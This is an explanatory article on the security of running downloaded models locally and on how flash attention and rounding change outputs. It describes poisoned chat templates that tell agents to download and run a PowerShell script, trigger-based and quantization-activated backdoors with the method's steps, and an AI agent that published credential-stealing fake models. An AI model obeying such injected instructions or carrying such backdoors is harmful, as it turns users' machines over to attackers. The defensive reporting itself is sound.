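
In autumn 2026 attackers targeted people who load models with `trust_remote_code` on. Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories under seven Hugging Face accounts. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarised the findings on the Russian security site SecurityLab. The repositories were disguised as tiny Qwen2 test models, the sort used to check that a server works, and the attackers aimed at owners of graphics-card servers who used Xinference and GPUStack.

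The most popular one, `MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny`, contained no model. Its Python code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency, disguised it as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and removed rival miners. Some versions also opened a reverse shell. A later version could break out of a container, the isolated environment in which many servers run such software, and take over the host machine.

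Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope deleted the accounts after Pluto Security complained, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face's automatic checks, from Protect AI and JFrog, missed the threat because it was in ordinary Python code. When Antipov's report came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the main repository, but a copy under another account was still available.

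The main repository had 28,412 recorded downloads by 28 October, but Pluto Security warns that downloads are not infections. The attackers' income supports this warning. Their main wallet received about $5,000, which 28,000 hijacked graphics cards would have earned in six days at even three cents a day each, and the campaign had been running since September. Pluto Security did see real victims. Nine machines, probably one company's cluster, began mining at the same moment and stopped about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed.

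Attackers can also automate this work. On 24 November JFrog caught an AI agent publishing a fake "llama-3.2-1b-tuned" whose files stole credentials. The code ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and sent the agent's credentials to Hugging Face, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. But an agent that can publish fake models this quickly makes it easy for attackers to replace the ones that hubs take down.

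### Five GGUF models and their altered templates

GGUF was considered safer than pickle because loading a GGUF file runs no code. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün, who publishes through the Malspark project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads by the next day. None of the five could infect a computer just by being loaded.

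The account `Mir2k` had uploaded two of the files. Each carried a remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, after the weights in a region that runtimes never read. One copy of the trojan was uncompressed and followed by half a megabyte of filler, to defeat scanners that check only the end of a file. The other was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus programs use to recognise a Windows program. The trojan could read saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch the screen and webcam, and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle.

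Nothing in a runtime would start this program, so the attackers needed the user to do it. The template added a system message, an instruction hidden from the user, that told the model to begin every answer with a line of code for PowerShell, the command tool built into Windows. If the user copied and ran that line, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the trojan and launched it. People who only chatted with the model saw the odd line at the top of each answer but were not infected.

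`Mir2k` uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and replaced those templates with altered ones on the 26th. Anyone who checked the template before then would have found nothing wrong with it. Those earlier downloads contain the trojan but not the line that starts it (Cornelißen, 2026, *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*).

The three files from the second account, `timdedid`, were identical copies of a small Qwen3 model and contained no hidden program. When the user's latest message contained the words "What is", their templates inserted a false system instruction that ordered any agent with access to PowerShell to download a script and run it in a hidden window. For this to work, the agent needed permission to run commands and the model had to obey. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories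 by 29 November, but Cornelißen found the same file that day in the public library of Ollama, a popular program that downloads and runs models with a single command. It had 173 downloads there.

Pillar Security (2025), an Israeli company, described the template attack in July 2025, well before anyone used it. It also said that an uploader could make Hugging Face's website display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a poisoned one. Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a desktop program for running local models, replied that they did not class this as a flaw in their platforms, which left the checking to users. That position is defensible for LM Studio, which cannot know what a template's author intended, but less so for Hugging Face, which displays the template and already scans uploads for malware.

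Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* describes laboratory tests of the method, run with Fujitsu Research of Europe on 18 models from seven families in four runtimes. The resulting paper, *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (2026), reports that a trigger phrase cut the models' accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% on average. The attackers could also make models print a web address of their choosing more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the models performed as usual. The attackers had not changed any weights, and Hugging Face's scanners flagged none of the test files.

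### How rare are malicious models?

Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories held GGUF files, which makes the rate among those about one in 45,000. Either rate is reassuring for someone who downloads a model from its maker's own account, but the true risk is higher for other people, for several reasons.

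Düzgün's published method checks chat templates, of which he parsed 572,184, and looks for bytes hidden in GGUF files. The GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes, and reading all of that in a day would take a connection of about 30 gigabytes a second, so he must have read only selected parts of the files. The scan could miss a template that misleads the model in ordinary language, as well as anything inside the weights. His result therefore covers only one kind of attack, and the fake Qwen2 models that Pluto Security found a month earlier worked differently.

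It also covered only a single point in time. Malicious repositories tend to be short-lived, and Hugging Face had already removed most of the year's known ones by 26 November. Three days later, attackers began a new wave of 3,501 Hugging Face pages advertising cheats for the game Roblox, along with at least 201 model repositories. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that the pages led visitors to a site where they had to paste a command into Windows. These victims wanted cheats rather than models, but `Mir2k` used the same trick, and Hugging Face's good reputation helps it work.

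Another audit, *Canary*, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, about six times Düzgün's rate. It uses a wider definition that includes templates that suppress content or change the model's words depending on what the user typed. Some of these may be experiments or demonstrations, as most of JFrog's finds in 2024 were. The true rate depends on which of these count as attacks, but malicious templates are rare by either count.

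A person's risk depends less on how common malicious files are across the whole hub than on how common they are among the files that person is likely to pick. All five of Düzgün's finds were advertised as "uncensored" or something similar, and `Mir2k` had also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as "Qwen4-27B". Attackers target models that people want but the official maker doesn't offer. Someone searching for these models faces a risk higher than one in 45,000, though nobody has measured how much higher.

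Download counts overstate the harm. Düzgün counts 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims" in his title, but explains in the text that the number of people affected can only be equal or lower. The two `Mir2k` models account for 1,946 of the downloads, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), and only copies fetched from 26 November onwards contained the line that starts the trojan. Users would then have had to paste that line to be infected. No one has reported a confirmed infection, and the number of infections could be zero or a few dozen.

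Scanners give only partial protection. Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the live `Mir2k` files. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's antivirus scan covers only files under 2 GB. A model stored at 4 bits per parameter reaches that size at about 4 billion parameters, and many models people run at home are larger.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

An attacker can train a model to misbehave even if its file contains no code, no malicious template and nothing after the last tensor. The attacker fine-tunes the model on ordinary examples mixed with some that pair a trigger, such as a rare phrase, with the behaviour they want. The finished model acts normally until the trigger appears. This hidden behaviour, called a backdoor, is stored in the values of millions of weights, none of which looks wrong by itself, so inspecting the file's structure cannot reveal it.

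*EvilModel* (2021) hid malware in the least significant digits of a network's weights, where small changes barely affect the answers. The malware does nothing until a second program extracts it. A backdoor needs no second program, because the model itself produces the harmful output, such as insecure code or a recommendation that somebody paid for.

Quantization gives attackers a way to make a backdoor appear only in the compressed copy. Rounding maps a range of values to one value. If a quantization scheme keeps steps of 0.1, then 0.26, 0.30 and 0.34 all become 0.3. An attacker can use this slack in three steps:

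1. Train the model to misbehave, then quantize it and note the rounded value of each weight.
2. Work out, for each weight, the range of original values that would round to the same result.
3. Train the full-precision model to behave well again, keeping every weight inside its range.

The full-precision model now passes its tests, but quantizing it brings back the misbehaving version, because each weight still rounds to the value it had after the first step. The person who quantizes it, and perhaps shares the result, may know nothing about the attack.

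The GGUF formats are harder to attack this way than simple rounding, because their rounding steps come from an optimisation that depends on the weights. Egashira, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2025) succeeded in *Mind the Gap* by using the rounding errors to estimate how far each weight could move. They tested three language models and nine GGUF quantization types. The quantized and full-precision versions differed by up to 88.7 percentage points in writing insecure code, 85.0 in inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1 in refusing harmless requests. These were text models, but a vision-language model contains the same kind of language model, which people compress in the same way.

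None of the malicious uploads found on hubs in 2026 used a backdoor in the weights, but the tools that found them did not check for one and may have missed some. Still, the attackers apparently wanted to steal passwords, and an ordinary trojan does that with less skill and makes money immediately.

Such backdoors can sometimes be detected. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that does not need to know the trigger in advance. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so careful prompting can draw those examples out. Their attention patterns also change in a recognisable way when the trigger is present. The scanner uses both traits, and works best when the backdoor produces one fixed output and less well when the output varies, as insecure code does. For quantized models, another precaution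 is to test the exact compressed file that people will run, although a test will miss any backdoor whose trigger it does not include.

### Servers left open, and hostile pictures

People can also expose themselves without downloading anything malicious. Ollama runs as a server that has no password and, by default, accepts requests only from programs on the same computer. Users who want to reach their model from a phone or another room often change the setting to accept outside connections. If the router or cloud service passes those on, anyone on the internet can use the server.

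The security companies SentinelOne and Censys tracked open Ollama servers for 293 days. SentinelOne's account, *Silent Brothers* (2026), puts the total at about 175,000 in 130 countries. This counts every server seen during the period, so fewer were open on any one day. About 30% were in China and 20% in the United States, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026). The researchers could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models and judged that 7.5% of those prompts could enable harm. In hundreds of cases, somebody had explicitly removed the model's safety limits.

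Strangers may use an open server to write spam or scam messages, which then come from the owner's address, and the owner pays for the electricity. They can also attack the program itself. *Bleeding Llama* analyses CVE-2026-7482, a flaw that let someone without a login make Ollama leak the contents of its memory by giving it a specially made GGUF file. llama.cpp's loader checks every read against the real length of the file and stops if the file is too short. Ollama's developers rewrote the loader in another programming language, and the new version did not behave the same way. On a shared server, the leaked memory could include other users' conversations.

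Loading a GGUF model file is usually harmless, but there has been an exception with vision models. Sonar, a company that makes code-checking tools, reported in 2025 that Ollama versions before 0.7.0 could write outside their allotted memory when reading a crafted GGUF file for Llama's vision models, which could let the file run code.

Multimodal models give attackers another way in, because the runtime has to decode a picture, recording or video before the model can use it. The decoding is usually done by older libraries written in C or C++, where a small mistake can let a crafted file overwrite memory. The worst known case is CVE-2026-22778 in vLLM, which combined two faults. When somebody sent an invalid image, vLLM's error message revealed an address in the server's memory. The second fault, in the video decoder of the widely used FFmpeg software, let a crafted video overwrite memory.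 Knowing the address made the second fault far easier to exploit, and together they could let an attacker run code on the server by sending it a video. The flaw affected vLLM from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1.

Less serious faults can be nearly as easy to trigger. In CVE-2026-22773, a one-pixel image crashed vLLM if it was running a model built on the Idefics3 vision design. In 2025 the developers fixed CVE-2025-6242, which let a supposed image link make vLLM fetch pages from the owner's private network.

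These vLLM flaws mainly threaten people who run a server that others can reach. On a laptop that accepts no outside requests, the hostile file has to come through the user, for example as an email attachment or a picture on a web page that an agent opens. llama.cpp is exposed in the same way. When it gained image and audio input in 2025, it relied on two small C libraries, stb_image for pictures and miniaudio for sound. The maintainers of stb warn that they discuss security bugs in public and may take a long time to fix them, and they advise projects that can't accept this to use something else.

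## How can a user protect the machine from a downloaded model?

The best precautions, all free, are to choose a model that the runtime already supports, download it as safetensors from its maker's own account, and run it under a user account that holds no passwords or keys. Using a supported model in safetensors format keeps the uploader's code off the machine, and the separate account limits the damage if hostile code gets in anyway. Scanners are less reliable than the badges on model pages suggest. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested four scanners on 41 malicious models from Hugging Face, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught 56%.

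### Keeping the uploader's code off the machine

If the runtime already contains a model's code, the user can leave `trust_remote_code` off. This blocks the most direct attack, hostile Python in the repository, which fake Qwen2 models used to mine cryptocurrency. It does not protect against a poisoned chat template, a malicious pickle file or a flaw in the runtime.

Updating the runtime closes known security flaws, but many installations get the update late. After Hugging Face repaired the kernel flaw in Transformers, weekly downloads of the repaired versions took 32 days to overtake those of the vulnerable ones, by Pluto Security's count. Three of the six most-downloaded Transformers versions of all time are vulnerable 4.57 releases. Automated systems that install set versions probably account for much of this, so the figures are only a rough guide to how people update at home.

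Updating is generally safer than staying on an old version, because attackers can read the published description of an old flaw but have to discover a new one. The kernel flaw was an exception, since an update introduced it and older versions were not affected. Every copy of the runtime needs the update. A desktop or phone app often contains its own build of llama.cpp, which changes only when the app's developer releases a new version.

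A user can next check the file format. According to Hugging Face, Transformers loads a repository's safetensors weights if it has them and otherwise opens the older pickle files. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 and found pickle-based models in 929 of them, including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. A user who never opens pickle files gives up fewer than one in ten of these repositories.

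For those repositories, a restricted loader like PyTorch's is a partial substitute, but it can be too strict. PickleBall, a research loader of this kind, blocked all 84 malicious models in its test set but also refused 51 of the 252 harmless ones.

Safetensors files can't run code, but the publisher still matters because the same repository may hold Python files and a template. Downloading from the original publisher avoids lookalike copies, but doesn't help if someone has hijacked the publisher's account. Uploaders can sign their changes with a cryptographic key. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a signature guarantees where a file came from, but not that it is safe.

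### Fixing the version and reading the code

Every change to a repository on Hugging Face has a 40-character identifier called a commit hash. A user who passes this hash to `from_pretrained` as the `revision` option gets that version each time instead of the newest. Hugging Face recommends this as an extra layer of security for models that include their own code. It also prevents an uploader from swapping files between the library's check and the download.

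The hash has to go into every loading call. Microsoft's script for Phi-4-multimodal makes three, for the preprocessor, the model and the generation settings, and doesn't specify a version in any of them. If a model's code is in a different repository from its weights, `revision` fixes only the version of the weights, and the user has to fix the code's version separately with `code_revision`.

Freezing a model's version protects against later changes, but it doesn't help if that version was already hostile, and it keeps old bugs. Custom code can also become incompatible with newer versions of the Transformers library. For example, in *Transformers update fixes*, varun92 had to change the custom code in Red Hat's copy of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a relative of Phi-4-multimodal, because Transformers 5.4.0 had altered the library's image processing and other parts of the library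 had changed too. Someone who freezes custom code may therefore have to freeze the library as well, and keep its known flaws. Built-in models mostly avoid this problem because the maintainers update their code together with the library.

Hugging Face's *Auto Classes* advises turning on `trust_remote_code` only for repositories the user trusts and whose code they have read. A model's arithmetic doesn't need to start other programs, open network connections, read files outside the model's folder or decode long strings of scrambled text, so code that does any of these calls for an explanation. Few hobbyists can review the code well, since it runs to thousands of lines and a hostile line can look like an ordinary download. If the user also keeps the code at a fixed version, they can read it carefully once and then check only what changed before moving to a newer version.

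Transformers also keeps old copies of remote code on the disk, in `~/.cache/huggingface/modules`. CERT/CC advises people to inspect or clear this folder from time to time.

### What scanners catch and what hubs enforce

Hugging Face scans every file with the antivirus program ClamAV at each change, according to its help page *Malware Scanning*. A second check lists the functions that each pickle file would import and highlights suspicious ones. The site also shows results from other companies' scanners, including JFrog's.

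Most pickle scanners compare the function names in a file with a list of known dangerous functions. An attacker can choose a dangerous function missing from the list, or package the file so that PyTorch can open it but the scanner can't. Lists also cause false alarms, because harmless models use some of the same functions. For example, loading many YOLO object-detection models requires `getattr`, a general-purpose Python function that attackers can also use.

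Ali and Case found their 41 malicious models with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs a model and records its requests to the operating system. Qin and colleagues used 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Caught, of the 41 models | Files it could read, of 1,051 | False alarms among harmless files it read | Missed among malicious files it read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
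| PickleScan | 56% | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 80% | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| ModelAudit | 93% | – | – | – |

PickleScan's zero in the last column leaves out seven malicious files it could not open. It did worse on the 41 models partly because some used Python's email and file-transfer functions, which its list omitted. Fickling's 80% means little if it also flags almost every harmless file. ModelAudit caught the most, but in another of Ali and Case's tests it flagged 91 of 252 harmless models. All 41 were models that ModelShield had detected, so the scanners might do better or worse on attacks that ModelShield misses.

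Malicious models are rare, so most scanner alerts are false alarms. In a sample of 10,000 uploads, the four scanners together flagged 565 models, and Ali and Case confirmed eight of them as malicious, or about one in 70.

The labels on Hugging Face have the same problem. Among the popular repositories, Qin and colleagues found 5,840 pickle files labelled "safe", 2,998 labelled "caution" and 21 labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found no malicious behaviour. Another 685 had no valid result. A missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting to start, is still running or has failed.

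Hugging Face can also label a file "Safe" without having a scanner that supports its format. In an experiment reported in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), the site gave that label to malicious test files in Skops, a format for smaller machine-learning models. Hugging Face warns that its pickle check is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final judgement to the user.

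Newer tools check behaviour instead of names. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models. It missed 37 of 84 malicious ones, though 23 of those only did harmless things when run, such as printing a message. It works on Linux and can't detect what an attack on Windows would do. DITTO, the scanner built by Qin and colleagues, works out what a pickle file would do without running it, then uses a language model to judge whether that looks like an attack. It caught all 92 malicious files with a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, but missed 24 of them when the team switched the language model to GPT-4.1-nano. For a home user, avoiding pickle files is simpler than scanning them.

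Hubs enforce little beyond this. Siddiq and colleagues compared five of them as they stood in October 2025.

| Hub | Who can publish | Automatic scans of uploads | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Anyone | At every upload | On model pages and beside files |
| ModelScope | Anyone | None documented | After download, for remote code |
| OpenCSG | Anyone | None documented | None documented |
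| OpenMMLab | People whose contributions the maintainers accept | None documented | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | Anyone | None documented | A prompt about trusting the repository |

Even on Hugging Face, the code examples that people copy from model pages had no warning next to `trust_remote_code`. Since no hub isolates a model's code, any isolation has to happen on the user's machine.

### Limiting what hostile code can reach

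Isolation helps whichever way the code got in, and each of the following steps takes away part of what hostile code could otherwise reach.

A user can run the model from a separate account that has no administrator rights and isn't logged in to email, cloud services or a browser. Code running there can't read the main account's private files or saved passwords, which attackers look for. One of the models that Ali and Case found collected environment variables, where developers often keep access keys, and sent them to an outside server. Another, disguised as a Llama model, searched the administrator's command history for credentials. If the account needs a Hugging Face login, a read-only token is enough, and a thief couldn't use it to upload files in the user's name. A separate account does not stop code from using the network or the graphics card.

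A container, such as one made with Docker, goes further by giving a program access only to the folders that the user shares with it. Sharing the whole home folder removes this protection. Containers use the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape. However, giving it full use of a graphics card often means taking the card away from the host, which is impractical on a laptop with only one.

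Giving a container access to the graphics card weakens the container's isolation. Nvidia's Container Toolkit passes the card's device files and the host's driver libraries into the container. The driver's core runs inside the host's kernel, so code in the container can send requests directly to a large piece of privileged software. The container also shares the card with the user's other programs, so it can fill the card's memory or crash the driver for all of them. Container images need as much care as models, because the toolkit itself has had flaws. One of these, CVE-2025-23266, allowed a specially made image to take over the host until Nvidia fixed it in 2025.

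The next step is to download the model and then cut off the network before loading it. Docker's `--network none` option blocks network access. Transformers has an offline setting, `HF_HUB_OFFLINE`, but it only stops the library from fetching files, and hostile code can ignore it, so the block has to come from the container or a firewall.

Good evidence supports cutting network access. Of the 41 malicious models, 14 made outgoing connections or tried to give an outsider control of the machine. Ali and Case class two of the 41 as real-world malware, and both relied on an outgoing connection. Cutting the network doesn't protect files that the code can delete or encrypt. It also stops a container from serving programs outside it, so someone who wants a local server needs a firewall rule that blocks only outgoing connections.

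The container should have read-only access to the model's folder. Otherwise hostile code could alter the weights, settings or template of this model, or of others stored beside it, and affect later sessions. Deleting the container after each session removes whatever the code wrote inside it, but not what it wrote to a shared output folder.

A runtime that answers requests from other programs should listen only at 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. Ollama does this by default, but vLLM accepts connections from every network the machine is on unless the user sets its `--host` option. In Docker, opening a port as `8000:8000` exposes it to the local network, while `127.0.0.1:8000:8000` keeps it on the machine. Listening only at 127.0.0.1 blocks other computers but not other programs on the same computer, and a web page in the user's browser can sometimes reach a local server too.

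On phones, the operating system provides much of this protection. Android and iOS give each app its own storage and make it ask before using the camera, the microphone or the whole photo library. A malicious model file that took over an app through a flaw in its runtime could normally reach only what that app can reach, though that may include every photo the user has shared with the app. Neither system asks the user before an ordinary app connects to the internet, so a phone user has no easy equivalent of `--network none` other than flight mode.

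### Two ways to load Phi-4-multimodal

Microsoft's model shows how much the choice of loading route matters, because the same weights work with two sets of code.

Following the model card's instructions means running Microsoft's script with the old packages the card lists. The script turns on `trust_remote_code`, so the newest Python files from Microsoft's repository run under the user's account.

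The other route uses the implementation built into newer versions of Transformers. The example in Hugging Face's *Phi4 Multimodal* loads the preprocessor and the model without `trust_remote_code`, then loads two adapters, one for speech and one for images. The program has to switch on the right adapter before each kind of question. Hugging Face marks the adapters as optional but warns that the base model will very likely not work well without them, so a user who skips them could get a program that runs without errors but gives poor answers.

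| What is within reach | Model card's route | Built-in route |
|---|---|---|
| Python code that runs | The repository's newest code and the installed libraries | The installed libraries |
| Documents, saved keys | The repository's code can read whatever the user can | Only through a flaw in a library |
| Network | The repository's code can connect anywhere | The libraries fetch model files, and the script fetches a sample photo and recording |
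| Other programs, startup settings | The repository's code can change whatever the user can | Only through a flaw in a library |
| Graphics card | Yes | Yes |
| If someone hijacks Microsoft's account | Their code runs at the next online load | They can change settings and weights, but not the code |

Nothing suggests that Microsoft's code is hostile. But running code from the model's repository is safe only if every future version of that repository is safe, whereas using the library's own code relies on the library's reviewers and on timely updates.

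If Transformers still prompts for permission to run remote code on the built-in route, the downloaded settings don't match the library's implementation. Agreeing would put the user back on the first route, so it is better to refuse and look for a version of the repository in the format the library reads.

Server software may require the user to run code from the model's repository. vLLM's recipe *microsoft/Phi-4-multimodal-instruct* includes `--trust-remote-code` in its command because the model's speech and image adapters require it. The recipe accepts vLLM 0.8.0 or later, including versions with the image and video flaw fixed in 0.14.1. Someone who wants this server should install a current version of vLLM, download the model repository at a fixed commit hash, read its Python files, and run the server in a container that can't make outgoing connections.

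### Which defences suit whom

A hobbyist can take most of the useful precautions in an afternoon: pick a built-in model in safetensors format, download it from the maker's own page, update the runtime, copy a commit hash, create a spare user account and check the server's address. Anyone who can do only some of this should start with the choice of model and file, which blocks most of the routes that the malicious uploads of 2026 used. The spare account matters most for people who try unfamiliar uploads.

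Containers with graphics-card access, firewall rules and scanning need an administrator to maintain them and judge the alerts, so they make sense for a company or university where many people load models on shared machines. Pluto Security suggests that such places also reject settings files that contain unexpected fields beginning with an underscore, and watch for unusual connections or file access while a model loads. An administrator can also keep a local store of audited models and let staff load only from there. The maintainers of Diffusers recommended a version of this to people who could not update at once, according to The Hacker News. Someone has to maintain the store and decide when each frozen copy is too old to keep.

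## What does flash attention change, and can it alter a model's answers?

Flash attention computes a model's attention step faster than the plain method and uses far less memory. It is not a safety risk in itself. Both methods would give the same answer with perfect arithmetic, but they round at different points, so switching between them can change a word in an answer and then everything after it. Bugs in the software around the attention step are a bigger worry, because they can make a model ignore part of its input without any error message.

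### The same sum, in blocks

Attention lets each token draw on the others. For every token the model computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. Stacking these lists gives three tables, Q, K and V, and the attention step computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

QKᵀ is a table of scores comparing every query with every key, with one row and one column per token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing too large. The softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying by V then gives each token a weighted average of the values. Every layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

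The plain method, called "eager" in Transformers, writes the whole score table to memory. For 8,192 tokens, the table has about 67 million scores (8,192 × 8,192), which take up 134 MB per head at 16 bits each. The language model in Phi-4-multimodal has 24 heads in each layer, so one layer needs about 3.2 GB. The runtime can free that memory before it starts the next layer, but the table grows with the square of the input's length. Microsoft's code turns each 448-pixel square of an image into 256 tokens, and the model accepts up to 64 squares. An image that uses all 64 comes to about 16,400 tokens and needs 12.9 GB per layer, more than the model's weights take up at 16 bits. The full 128,000-token context would need about 786 GB per layer.

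Splitting the table into blocks saves this memory. Each softmax weight depends on the total of its whole row, so *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) keeps two running numbers for each row, the largest score so far and the total so far, and rescales the earlier blocks whenever a larger score turns up.

Take a row with scores 2, 1, 3 and 0 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, in two blocks:

1. In the first block the largest score is 2. Measured against it, the two exponentials are 1 and 0.368. Their total is 1.368, and the weighted sum of the values is 17.36.
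2. In the second block the largest score is 3. The exponentials are 1 and 0.050, the total is 1.050 and the weighted sum is 31.99.
3. The largest score has risen from 2 to 3, so the first block's results shrink by a factor of 0.368, to 0.503 and 6.39.
4. Adding the blocks gives a total of 1.553 and a weighted sum of 38.38. Dividing one by the other gives 24.71.

Computing the row all at once also gives 24.71. Dao and colleagues proved that the method always returns the exact result and that its extra memory grows in proportion to the number of tokens, not its square. For the 8,192-token layer above, the running values take up less than 2 MB.

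Flash attention is faster because it moves less data to and from slow memory. It works in blocks that fit in the small memory on the chip itself, which on Nvidia's A100 delivers about 19 terabytes a second, compared with up to 2 for the main memory. In a training test on GPT-2, an old text model, flash attention did 13% more arithmetic than the standard method but moved 4.4 GB instead of 40.3 GB, and took 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7.

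Later versions of flash attention are designed for particular generations of Nvidia chips. The second targets Ampere and the third targets Hopper, a data-centre generation, according to *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The fourth targets Blackwell, and it replaces the chip's own exponential function with a polynomial approximation that runs on faster circuits, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. All versions use the same formula, but they round differently.

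### Eager, SDPA and flash attention compared

Most users have a third option, PyTorch's scaled dot-product attention (SDPA) function, which chooses among several routines according to the hardware and the input. One of these is a flash attention routine, so people can get most of the benefit without installing anything extra.

| | Eager | SDPA | Flash attention package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the setting in Transformers | `eager` | `sdpa` | `flash_attention_2` |
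| Source | Ordinary PyTorch steps in the model's code | Part of PyTorch | Separate `flash_attn` package |
| Keeps the full score table | Yes | Only in its slowest fallback routine | No |
| Hardware | Any | Any that PyTorch supports | Mainly Nvidia cards from Ampere on |
| Can return the attention scores | Yes | No | No |

The last row matters to anyone who wants to see which parts of an image influenced an answer. If a program asks for the attention scores, Microsoft's SDPA code prints a warning and falls back to the eager method, while its flash attention code returns no scores and gives no warning. The attention setting in Microsoft's code also controls whether the image encoder uses flash attention, so changing it can affect how the model processes the picture as well as the text.

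The flash attention package can be slower than SDPA. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed a 7-billion-parameter text model answering one user on an Nvidia H100, with about 2,000 tokens of context. Each new token took 17.07 milliseconds with SDPA and 24.16 with the package. Flash attention saves little while a model writes its answer, because the model computes only one new row of the table at a time. It saves the most while the model reads the prompt, a stage that Chen's figures leave out. Someone who asks short questions about small pictures may gain nothing from the package. Someone who loads video or many pages at once could run out of memory without some form of flash attention.

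### How rounding changes an answer

Computers store these numbers with limited precision and round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows this with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 in bfloat16, the 16-bit format that many small models use. The next number above 1 that bfloat16 can hold is 1.0078.

- Adding the small numbers first gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 gives 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078.
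- Adding 1.0 to 0.0016 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1, so the result is 1.

In 32-bit arithmetic both orders give the same result for these numbers, although other sums can differ in the last digit. An attention step adds thousands of products, and a graphics card adds them in groups whose size depends on the chip and the routine. Eager, SDPA and flash attention group them differently.

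The difference usually doesn't change the answer, because one token is far more probable than the rest, but it can when two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model's next word had a 49.75% probability of being "know" and 43.91% of being "have". On a different set-up, the same model's probabilities were 46.65% for "have" and 46.64% for "know". The runs used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, so the two answers diverged at that word.

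Once two answers differ, they stay different, because each new token depends on all the text before it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where a tiny shift changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter". The rest of the text then has to fit that ingredient. Longer answers have more chances to diverge because they contain more near-ties between possible next tokens.

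### How often answers differ

Moving a model to a different graphics card often changes its text. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave three text models of 3 to 8 billion parameters the same mathematics and science problems on three Nvidia cards, with identical software and greedy decoding. At 16-bit precision, the text differed between at least two of the cards for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the test.

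A change in a model's text does not always make its answer wrong. Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of four text models on 12 set-ups, which varied the type of graphics card, the number of cards and the batch size (how many requests the card processes at once). Across these set-ups, each model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 percentage points. The widely quoted figure of 9% comes from one reasoning model on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, so 9% is fewer than three problems. Reasoning models are more prone to this variation because they write thousands of tokens before answering. The variation almost vanished at 32 bits.

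These experiments changed the hardware and the batch size, not the attention setting, so they are only indirect evidence about switching from eager to flash attention. Cooper and colleagues came closest to isolating attention. They left the attention routine unchanged but replaced the arithmetic in the model's other large layers with a 32-bit version that gives identical bits on all three cards. Across the 12 tests, the output still differed on only one problem, because of a single token among the 381,426 in that test, and the final answer was the same. They traced the difference to the attention routine on the H100, whose output was off by about six parts in 100 million. The attention routine probably contributes more at 16 bits.

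The same data allow a rough estimate for ordinary use. Cooper and colleagues measure the lead of the top token over the runner-up in nats, where a lead of x nats makes the top token eˣ times as probable. Changing cards at 16 bits typically shifted that lead by 0.063 nats. Between 0.4% and 1.1% of tokens had a smaller lead than that, and about half of the shifts go in the direction that closes the gap, so between 0.2% and 0.5% of tokens could flip. For an answer of L tokens and a flip chance of p per token,

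chance of a different answer = 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

This gives about 4% to 10% for a 20-token caption, and between a third and two thirds for a 200-token description. These figures are only rough estimates, because Cooper and colleagues' predictions from this kind of calculation were typically about 1.5 times too high, and they tested no images.

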